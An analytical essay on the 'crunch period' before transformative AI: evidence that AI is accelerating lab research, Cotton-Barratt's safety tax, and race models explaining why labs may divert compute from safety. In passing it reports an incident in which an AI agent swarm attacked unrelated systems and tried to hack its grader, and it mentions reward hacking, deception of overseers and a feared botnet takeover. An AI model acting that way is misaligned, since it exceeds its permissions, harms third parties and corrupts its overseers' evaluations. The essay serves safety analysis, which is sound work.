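# Safety capacity in the crunch period just before transformative AI

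## What is the crunch period, and has it begun?

The crunch period, or "crunch time", is the months or few years just before transformative AI, when AI systems take over much of the research that produces better AI systems. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. The Industrial Revolution raised annual growth in the leading economies from well under 1% to around 2%.

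The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs. There are only a few, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their capability research makes models more able, and their safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes testing, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend). The two kinds of research overlap, since a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell. Both need compute, which is the chips and processing time used to train models, run them and try out ideas. Safety capacity is the people, compute, model access and AI labour available for making AI safe.

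The crunch period worries people in AI safety because the need for alignment work may peak in those months, just when labs racing each other have the strongest reason to move compute and staff into capability research. How urgent this is depends partly on whether the period has already started.

### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used "crunch time" for the whole present era and likened it to the hour before a final exam. In a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre used the narrower term "final crunch time" for the last few months or years, to distinguish it from plain "crunch time", which could mean the entire century. Tyre regretted that readers dropped the word "final".

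Two years later Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Slowing AI*, asked why time near the end might be worth more than earlier time. Stronger models speed up safety research. Researchers have a clearer idea of what the dangerous models will look like, and governments and labs are more alert. Labs can also cover the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make a model aligned as well as capable, because the model that needs aligning exists by then. Stein-Perlman tentatively concluded that late time is broadly more valuable, but thought it unclear how much more, and for which goals. Many of the advantages depend on people realising that they are near the end.

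Tyre's final crunch time is defined by what comes after it, which nobody can see in advance, but Ajeya Cotra's version depends on what is happening inside the labs, so somebody could check it. Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Cotra described the moment when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading lab. From then on, a decade or more of ordinary progress might take a year or two, or less. Cotra hopes society will redirect as much of that AI labour as possible from further capability gains to protection.

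### How AI speeds up AI research

AI research is a cycle. Researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment, and use the result to decide what to try next. The ideas that work go into the next model. If the current model can do some of those steps faster than people, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the steps itself. When the cycle runs with little human help, people in the field call it recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

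The steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall speedup. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot shrink, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. Experiments also need chips, and better software does not build chip factories. Cotra treats automating those factories, and the production of their machines and raw materials, as a further feedback loop that would probably close later.

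The AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, uses two milestones to mark the start and end of the fast stretch, which forecasters call takeoff. It starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a lab's coding without human programmers. It ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Cotra, who credits a version of the second term to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defines it as AI that beats any human expert at tasks a person could do remotely from a computer. In February, Cotra expected it in the early 2030s. The crunch period can begin somewhat before takeoff, since AI may do much of the research while people still write and check some of the code. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the project's leader, Kokotajlo (2026), guessed at a 50% chance that AI companies automate the whole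 research process by the end of 2028.

### What to watch for

Cotra puts most weight on observed productivity, meaning whether a lab's researchers are finding new insights faster than before. This evidence arrives late but is hard to dispute. An earlier sign is the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Labs often announce how much of their code AI writes, but requiring a human to approve every change still limits speed. Handing review to AI lets the feedback loop accelerate, and also shows how far a lab has come to defer to its models.

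Cotra also proposes that labs publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, instead of when a product ships. A lab could keep its best model for its own research. Outsiders would then misjudge the pace of AI progress because of the internal gap, which is the difference in ability between a lab's best internal model and the best model outsiders can use.

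Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to get and, in Cotra's view, the least informative. Scores climb and flatten near the top, and then a harder test replaces the old one. Cotra doubted that even perfect scores on the benchmarks of the time would show that a model threatened the world. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. In an early randomised trial by METR, AI tools slowed software developers down, though Cotra did not expect that result to last.

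METR mainly tries to make scores meaningful by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The current figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

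METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate of a model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Saturation had already made estimates from the older task set imprecise. Cotra (2026) noted in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

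Equal multiples of the time horizon do not always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the early part of METR's curve more than the recent part, because difficulty above half an hour climbs fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs.

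A bigger doubt concerns work that can't be graded automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

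### The case that it has begun

Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI now writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and does a growing part of the research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jungco (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and Fortune (2026) put the median researcher's spending on agents at more than $600 a day. These figures show that researchers use agents heavily, but not how much faster the research goes.

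The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publicly relies on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. By that measure, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

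That same week Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. A lab meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

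Cotra also worked out how much help researchers must be getting if overall progress has doubled. Capability depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gains

The growth rates of training compute and algorithms add up to the total growth rate. If each supplied half of the growth before, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before to double the total rate. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.

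Algorithmic gains require both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra guesses that after several months of it, the speed-up would need about 10 times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

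That agreement deserves less weight than it might seem. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was poor evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The estimate also depends heavily on how much progress is assumed to have sped up. If it has sped up by only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation implies that only two to three times the labour is needed, before any correction for ideas getting harder to find.

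### The case that it has not

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence also fits a smaller acceleration. In a forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and read it as one jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the original index, found faster progress on three measures, but these rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to everything that research requires.

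OpenAI's own data, updated in "The jagged frontier", the November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), look uneven. Agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That is roughly even odds on a job of a few hours, which is far short of 27 hours. The agents did much better at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). OpenAI described humans as "still central" to AI development.

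Naam (2026) made that comparison systematically in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths that extrapolations from METR's chart imply for equally capable models. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

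These findings conflict with METR's assessment less than they appear to. Naam's numbers measure how long a job an agent can finish alone, whereas METR was estimating how fast a lab's models improve. A researcher who hands out a dozen short jobs a day and discards the failures may get far more done, even if no agent could run a project. Naam's evidence counts heavily against the idea that AI has automated AI research, and Cotra's February condition, full or nearly full automation at the leading lab, remains unmet. But the weaker condition, that AI does much of the work and has sped up progress by doing so, probably holds at Anthropic and may hold at OpenAI. In that sense the crunch period has probably begun. Nobody can be certain yet, because the definition also requires transformative AI to follow within a few years, and the acceleration could stall first.

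### The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI's September post conceded, as Fortune reported, that the company does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. If progress is speeding up before anyone has that knowledge, it matters who will be working on the problem, and with what. The argument about safety capacity in the crunch period has eight premises:

1. The need for alignment work peaks in the crunch period, when the models that most need aligning exist and AI labour can make each safety researcher far more productive.
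2. Labs in a race then face their strongest pressure towards diversion, a fall in the share of compute, staff or AI labour that goes to safety because capabilities seem more pressing.
3. Labs have already let safety give way when it competed with speed.
4. Automated research can speed up safety work greatly, but only if somebody gives it compute and can trust its results.
5. The window is short. This is the part of the crunch period in which AI is strong enough to speed up safety work greatly and people can still control it, and nobody can make up afterwards for work left undone.
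6. Rules and pledges will not reliably keep compute on safety. That includes pledges of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work has time to keep up.
7. Researchers outside the labs can get models and compute good enough for useful work.
8. Outside funders and institutes can act in time, and labs would use their results.

The first six premises describe a problem the labs are unlikely to solve on their own. The last two determine whether it would help to build independent capacity, meaning safety capacity at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and funders outside the frontier labs.

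## Why would the need for alignment work peak so late?

The models that most need aligning are those that could do enormous harm if their goals were wrong, and nobody has built one yet. Researchers can work on weaker models, but some of the behaviour they worry about appears only once a model can carry out long plans, notice that it is being tested, or deceive the people checking it.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called the general problem nearsightedness. Someone who spent a decade making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another risk mattered more, that they had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

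### What early models could teach

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to address their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that spending an extra year or two learning from them could greatly reduce the risk.

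Amodei's claim is about when a slowdown would have been worthwhile. It does not imply that research on early models taught nothing about later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) dates Amodei's work on AI's risks to 2016. That work produced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described a problem that models now have, "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task.

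Other early ideas lasted too. About two and a half years before the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra and the host, Rob Wiblin, recorded a conversation in which Cotra discussed using probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to catch dangerous conversations. Cotra also warned that training a model out of bad behaviour might teach it to hide the behaviour. In the later interview, Wiblin noted that probes had since become fairly standard and that research had more or less confirmed the warning.

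So people could name many of the problems before any model showed them, but they could not measure how often the problems occurred or find out which remedies worked, which is most of what alignment researchers now do. Amodei's comparison is too harsh on early research, but it is a reasonable description of early experiments. The view also suits his interests, since he heads a company that did not slow down in 2023.

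### Costlier mistakes and cheaper labour

The same flaw does more damage in a more capable model. Amodei's example is an incident this year involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work, but the damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no worse aligned swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If that is right, alignment has to improve with every generation of models to keep the expected harm from rising.

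Late work also takes less effort. Cotra points out that much safety research closely resembles the machine-learning research that AI will be doing by then. Cotra's friends who already get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. Where AI is still weak, people could use some of its research ability to fill the gap, for example by building a model that is good at moral philosophy or at defending against biological weapons.

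This last reason is different from the other two. Dangerous new models increase the amount of alignment work needed, whereas AI labour lowers the cost of doing it. AI labour also lowers the cost of capability research, so whether safety work keeps up depends on which of the two it helps more.

### The safety tax

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about the timing of safety work for more than a decade, offers a way to think about this in *Safety tax functions*. Suppose that a technology at capability level C needs safety level S to avert the risk. Cotton-Barratt measures both by the resources that go into them, such as money or researcher-months, so that one can divide one by the other:

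safety tax = total safety investment needed ÷ total capability investment

A tax of 10% means spending $1 on safety for every $10 on capabilities.

The extra work needed to keep a technology safe and reliable changes as the technology develops. Some problems have a lasting solution. For example, engineers protect signals from noise with error-correcting codes, which add only a small overhead each time. Computer security, by contrast, is never finished, because new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Most technologies have some problems of each kind.

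Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. A technology too weak to do harm needs little safety work. A mature technology only needs people to keep applying known safety measures, because the important research is done. In between, people have to apply safety measures and also do the research to find them. Cotton-Barratt allows for several peaks, or for none above the final level if the safety research finishes early.

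The peak is harder to meet if it is higher, and also if it comes suddenly. The tax is the ratio of total safety spending to total capabilities spending, so a moderate rise in it can require a drastic change in current spending. As an invented example, take a lab that has spent 100 units on capabilities and 10 on safety. Its next model requires another 20 units of capabilities spending and raises the required tax from 10% to 30%. The lab now needs 36 units of safety work in total, so it must spend 26 more on safety while it spends 20 on capabilities. Safety's share of its spending has to rise from 9% in the past to 57% for the new model.

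### Why the peak may fall in the middle

In a follow-up post about AI, Cotton-Barratt uses "tax" to mean the resources needed to avoid an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He guesses that this tax peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning clearly better than the best humans but well short of what AI could eventually become.

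AI that is about as clever as people has few ways to cause such a catastrophe. It would struggle to gain power on its own. It could hardly run a rival AI lab in secret, because a leading lab needs a lot of compute and a large organisation. It might try to steer an existing lab from inside, but the lab controls the hardware and can look for signs of this, so the AI would have to know far more about the situation than its overseers did.

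Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to have fallen again by the time of strong superintelligence. Earlier systems will have worked out much of the general theory of aligning smarter ones, and developers will have had a lot of practice from having to align moderately superintelligent models. Researchers may also know how to build minds that mostly think in safe ways from the start and need little checking. A new kind of AI could make some of this knowledge obsolete, though probably not all of it.

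The need therefore peaks in the middle period, when the systems are dangerous and the methods are unfinished. The argument is informal, and Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in it. The weakest step is the claim that the tax later falls, since it assumes developers get through the middle period with enough control to learn from it. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident also suggests that agents can do serious harm before they outthink people, although even Amodei's botnet would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

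Mild superintelligence would arrive near the end of the crunch period or soon after it. Developers need safety research before they build the system that depends on it, so demand for that research would be greatest during the crunch period.

### When capability research pulls ahead

Cotton-Barratt's second reason for a peak in the middle concerns automation. Once AI does most of the research, the useful work that a lab gets from a dollar depends on how well AI has automated that kind of research. The share it must spend on safety becomes:

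required spending ratio = required ratio of useful work × (capability speed-up ÷ safety speed-up)

Suppose safe development takes one unit of useful safety work for every ten of capability work. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only four times, a lab has to spend 25% as much on safety as on capabilities, up from 10%. If the speed-ups are the other way round, 4% is enough.

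Cotton-Barratt thinks a large gap between the automation of safety research and that of capabilities research is most likely in the middle period. Before then, people do the automating at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead of another. Later, strong superintelligence could probably automate every field well. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. The gap could just as easily favour safety, but the period would still be dangerous because nobody could count on that.

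There are also reasons to expect capability research to get ahead of alignment research. Researchers can measure capability gains on benchmarks, and clear scores make it easier to train AI to do capability research. Good measures of safety are harder to design. Unlike capability research, alignment research may also require philosophical judgement to recognise which approaches are actually safer. The models' poor results on METR's evaluation-design and philosophy tasks fit this.

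Cotra's observation about safety researchers suggests that the lag will be uneven. Alignment experiments may speed up about as much as capability research does, while judgement about what to test and whether to believe the result falls behind. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the lag closes as AI understands the subject more deeply and relies less on simple scores.

### Work that has to start early

Even if the demand for alignment work peaks late, different kinds of safety work respond differently to delay.

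| Kind of work | What waiting gains | What waiting costs | On balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models | The dangerous models exist, and AI can run many of the tests | Less time to fix what the tests find | Gains |
| Theory | AI may do each step faster | Steps that build on each other cannot run side by side | Unclear |
| Physical defences | Better designs | Years of building and stockpiling | Loses |
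| Public agreement | Stronger evidence and more attention | Years of drafting and bargaining | Mostly loses |
| Trained people and organisations | A better idea of which skills matter | Years of training and growth | Loses most |

Theory is the hardest of these to place. It may need a long chain of insights, each depending on the one before, which Ord calls serial depth. Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and a million AI researchers working in parallel for a few months may not reach the end of such a chain. Ord was less sure of this than of anything else in the essay, and noted that examples from business suggest delays of a couple of years at most, but the whole crunch period might last no longer than that. However, Cotra suggested in February that funders should lean towards mathematical safety work if AI turned out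 to be very good at mathematics, and it has. It may therefore be worth leaving theory to AI where researchers can state it as precise conjectures, but probably not the decision about which conjectures matter.

Physical defences are a clearer case. Cotra's example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines against an engineered pandemic, which takes a long time whatever happens in AI research. AI might become good at designing pathogens before it is much help in running factories.

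Public agreement becomes somewhat easier with time, because people rarely accept burdensome rules against a danger they cannot see. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly pushed for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs, because nothing stronger had seemed possible. In Amodei's view, the evidence then became undeniable within a few months, above all when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how serious the cybersecurity risks were.

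Even so, some agreements have to come early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a deal to share power after AI overtakes humans, which the parties can make only before any of them has won. Reforms to slow institutions also have to come early. Cotton-Barratt draws a similar conclusion from the safety tax and wants more political groundwork now, so that governments and labs can agree to accept a high tax when it is needed.

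People and organisations take the longest to develop. Ord estimated that one hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) lists other projects that take years to produce results, including doctorates, new research fields and new organisations. A book takes about five years to have an effect. Ord still considers such projects good bets because he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, with a median date of 2038. They look much worse to anyone who expects automated AI research as soon as Kokotajlo does. METR's October evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, which came after Ord's forecast, is a reason to favour the shorter projects, but not to drop the longer ones.

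### A late peak is no reason to start late

It could be true that most of the need comes late and still be a mistake to leave most of the work until then. One reason is that nobody knows the date. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years out. When nobody knows within a factor of a hundred how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra hour is then worth less the more hours other people will put in. This gives:

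value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (pₛ ÷ pₗ) × (nₛ ÷ nₗ) × (rₗ ÷ rₛ)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work done on the problem by the time someone needs the answer. Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3. They thought the soon case was much less likely, but direct work on it came out about three times as valuable because so few people would have time to contribute. A second model, in which work done today also attracts more work later, favoured the later case by about half. Individual estimates varied enough to reverse either result.

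The soon case runs to 2035, so it includes Cotra's early-2030s forecast for top-expert-dominating AI. In that case, anyone who had put off all alignment work until the date was clear would have lost most of the time available. Ord makes the same point about governments, arguing that the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until the events are upon them, when only knee-jerk responses will be left.

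The logarithm also helps with choosing what to do first. An hour that a person spends now on problems AI is good at will hardly affect the total, because AI labour will add an enormous amount of work on them later. An early hour keeps its value on problems AI is bad at, where AI labour will add much less. Cotra also suggests, for a different reason, that people specialise now in whatever will be hardest for AI in the crunch period.

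Late work may also fall short even with AI's help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even counting the labs' plans to speed up the research with AI. Cotra is more optimistic but describes an unlucky order of events in which AI becomes very good at improving AI but stays poor at everything else, including safety research. People would then know they were in the crunch period but have little useful AI labour for safety, so they would depend mostly on work humans had already done.

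## Why would a lab in a race spend less on safety at that point?

A lab that gives chips to safety research gives up the capability experiments those chips could have run. Once AI does the research, the lab also gives up capability researchers, because its AI workers run on the same chips. Their discoveries this month would have improved next month's AI workers, so the lab's capability research is slower in later months too.

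Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. At full speed, a lab covers this distance in 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and it covers the second half in the last three months. By Gan's formula, a lab that follows the same path a month later trails by about 1% of the distance at the start and by a quarter of it at the end. Cotra described the same effect to 80,000 Hours. If companies all grow at the same steady rate, the ratios between them stay fixed, but if the growth rate itself rises, from 2% to 4% to 8%, the company that reaches each milestone first pulls further ahead.

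In Gan's calibration, half of a lab's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and the rest to serving customers. Doubling the safety share to 10% by taking compute from research would delay the lab by about 18 days over 18 months. A lab with no rivals might accept that delay. But Cotra bets that the leading few companies will be within a month of each other when crunch time starts, in which case 18 days would be more than half the lead.

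The lab could also take the chips from its customers, as Gan assumes it does when it speeds up. But customers pay, so a real lab may find it easier to take chips from the safety team.

### A table for two labs

In this example, two equally matched labs each choose whether to show restraint, by keeping their planned safety compute, or race, by moving that compute to capability research. A lab gets a payoff of 100 if it wins and there is no catastrophe, and nothing otherwise. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% if both show restraint, 70% if one races and 60% if both race. A lab racing alone wins 80% of the time. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives Lab A's expected payoff, then Lab B's.

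| | Lab B shows restraint | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shows restraint | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| Lab A races | 56, 14 | 30, 30 |

A lab that races alone, for example, gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56. Lab A gets more by racing whether Lab B holds back (56 instead of 45) or races (30 instead of 14). The same is true for B, so both race and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The petition said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone.

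The dilemma goes away if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 50% when one lab races and 40% when both do. Racing alone now pays 40, which is less than the 45 from mutual restraint. Neither lab wants to race if it is confident that the other won't, but each still does better by racing if the other does (20 against 10). This is a stag hunt, and what the labs need in it is assurance about each other. An online essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that the real race is of this kind. In its model, the game is a stag hunt when

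probability of catastrophe > W ÷ (W + D)

where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a catastrophe would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough, and the essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at least that high.

However, the essay is about whether to build superintelligence at all, whereas a lab can cut safety in small steps, each adding too little risk to deter it. Suppose that moving a small amount of compute out of safety raises a lab's chance of winning by 2% of its current value and lowers everyone's chance of survival by 1%. The lab gains on balance, so it makes the move, and so does its rival. After ten moves each, neither is more likely to win than at the start, and the chance of survival has fallen by about 18%.

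### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) is the best-known formal treatment. Each of n teams has a random capability c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

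In the simplest version no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

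In this model, letting two teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because the leader then cuts safety just far enough to keep the other team from competing. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so it takes less care when its lead is smaller.

The model leaves out a lot. Capability is random, so research spending and the feedback from AI research play no part. Safety precautions always slow a team down. There are no customers, and each team decides only once, so no team can learn from a near miss or respond to a rival's move. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding uncertain information, levels of enmity that differ between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Their result explains why teams can become less cautious, but it can't be used to predict how far a real lab would cut its safety budget.

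*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and less into safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

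Gan calculates that with three racing labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a lab accepts one more month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 points. Under a common rule for all three labs, 0.25 points would be enough. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only its own third of the danger, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for commercial leadership. Gan inferred the 7.5 by assuming that racing labs put half their compute into research and working out how much commercial leadership would have to matter to them. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the 8.3 falls to 1.7.

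### A smaller share of a larger total

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if this plan fails, the most likely reason will be that the labs didn't redirect enough AI labour to safety. They have not said what fraction they would redirect, and competitive pressure will be strongest when they need to make the shift. As an illustration, a lab with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might have only 100 of them working on safety. Wiblin had expected the most likely reason to be that alignment proved too hard, which Cotra thought possible but less likely. This ranking of the two reasons is an informed guess. Cotra also doubts that any large corporation can change course suddenly, and would like labs to gradually increase the share of their internal AI compute that goes to safety.

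As Cotra pointed out, 100 safety workers might still be more than the lab had when they were all human. The share of resources going to safety can fall while the amount rises. Suppose a lab's compute quadruples from 100 units to 400, while the safety share falls from 5% to 2%. This counts as diversion, but safety compute still rises by 60%, from 5 units to 8.

Eight units can be enough for a job of fixed size, such as testing a model for a known list of dangers, but not for one that grows with the lab's other work. If four times as many agents need four times as much monitoring, work that took 5 units now takes 20. If the new models also raise the safety tax, as Cotton-Barratt expects in the middle period, even a steady 5% would fall short.

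Time matters as well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, each model is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. If a generation of models shrinks from 12 months to 6 while safety compute rises from 5 units to 8, the total safety compute per generation falls from 60 unit-months to 48. At 8 units, a generation would have to last at least seven and a half months to match the earlier total.

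Compute may matter less to safety research than these calculations imply. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. On that assumption, cutting the share from 5% to 2% slows learning by only 18%, but extra compute also helps less. Raising the share to 25% at all three racing labs lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The drop isn't larger partly because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

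### Selfish reasons to spend on safety

Customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or makes things up, so a lot of alignment work is also product development. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It also argues that frontier companies neglect forward-looking research into unlikely but catastrophic failures, which no customer is paying them to prevent.

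Skipping safety precautions can also lose a developer customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but buyers may find out who skipped precautions and refuse the product. If skipping them doubles a developer's speed, its share of a market with one equally fast rival rises from half to two-thirds. Once the chance of exposure passes 25%, that gain is too small to justify the risk, unless there is also a prize for finishing first.

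Misaligned models also slow research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release among setbacks that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. The delays are at least comparable to the 18 days that doubling the safety share adds in Gan's calibration, although nobody knows whether the extra safety work would have prevented the incidents.

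These incentives apply only to failures that somebody notices. A model that serves customers well but deceives its overseers does its lab no harm until the deception is discovered. Looking for hidden misalignment mostly brings a lab bad news and delay, so a race is likely to change which safety work gets done as well as how much. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying that safety is good for business, but even he thinks the commercial benefits won't be enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he predicted that the intensity of the race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of AI acting on its own.

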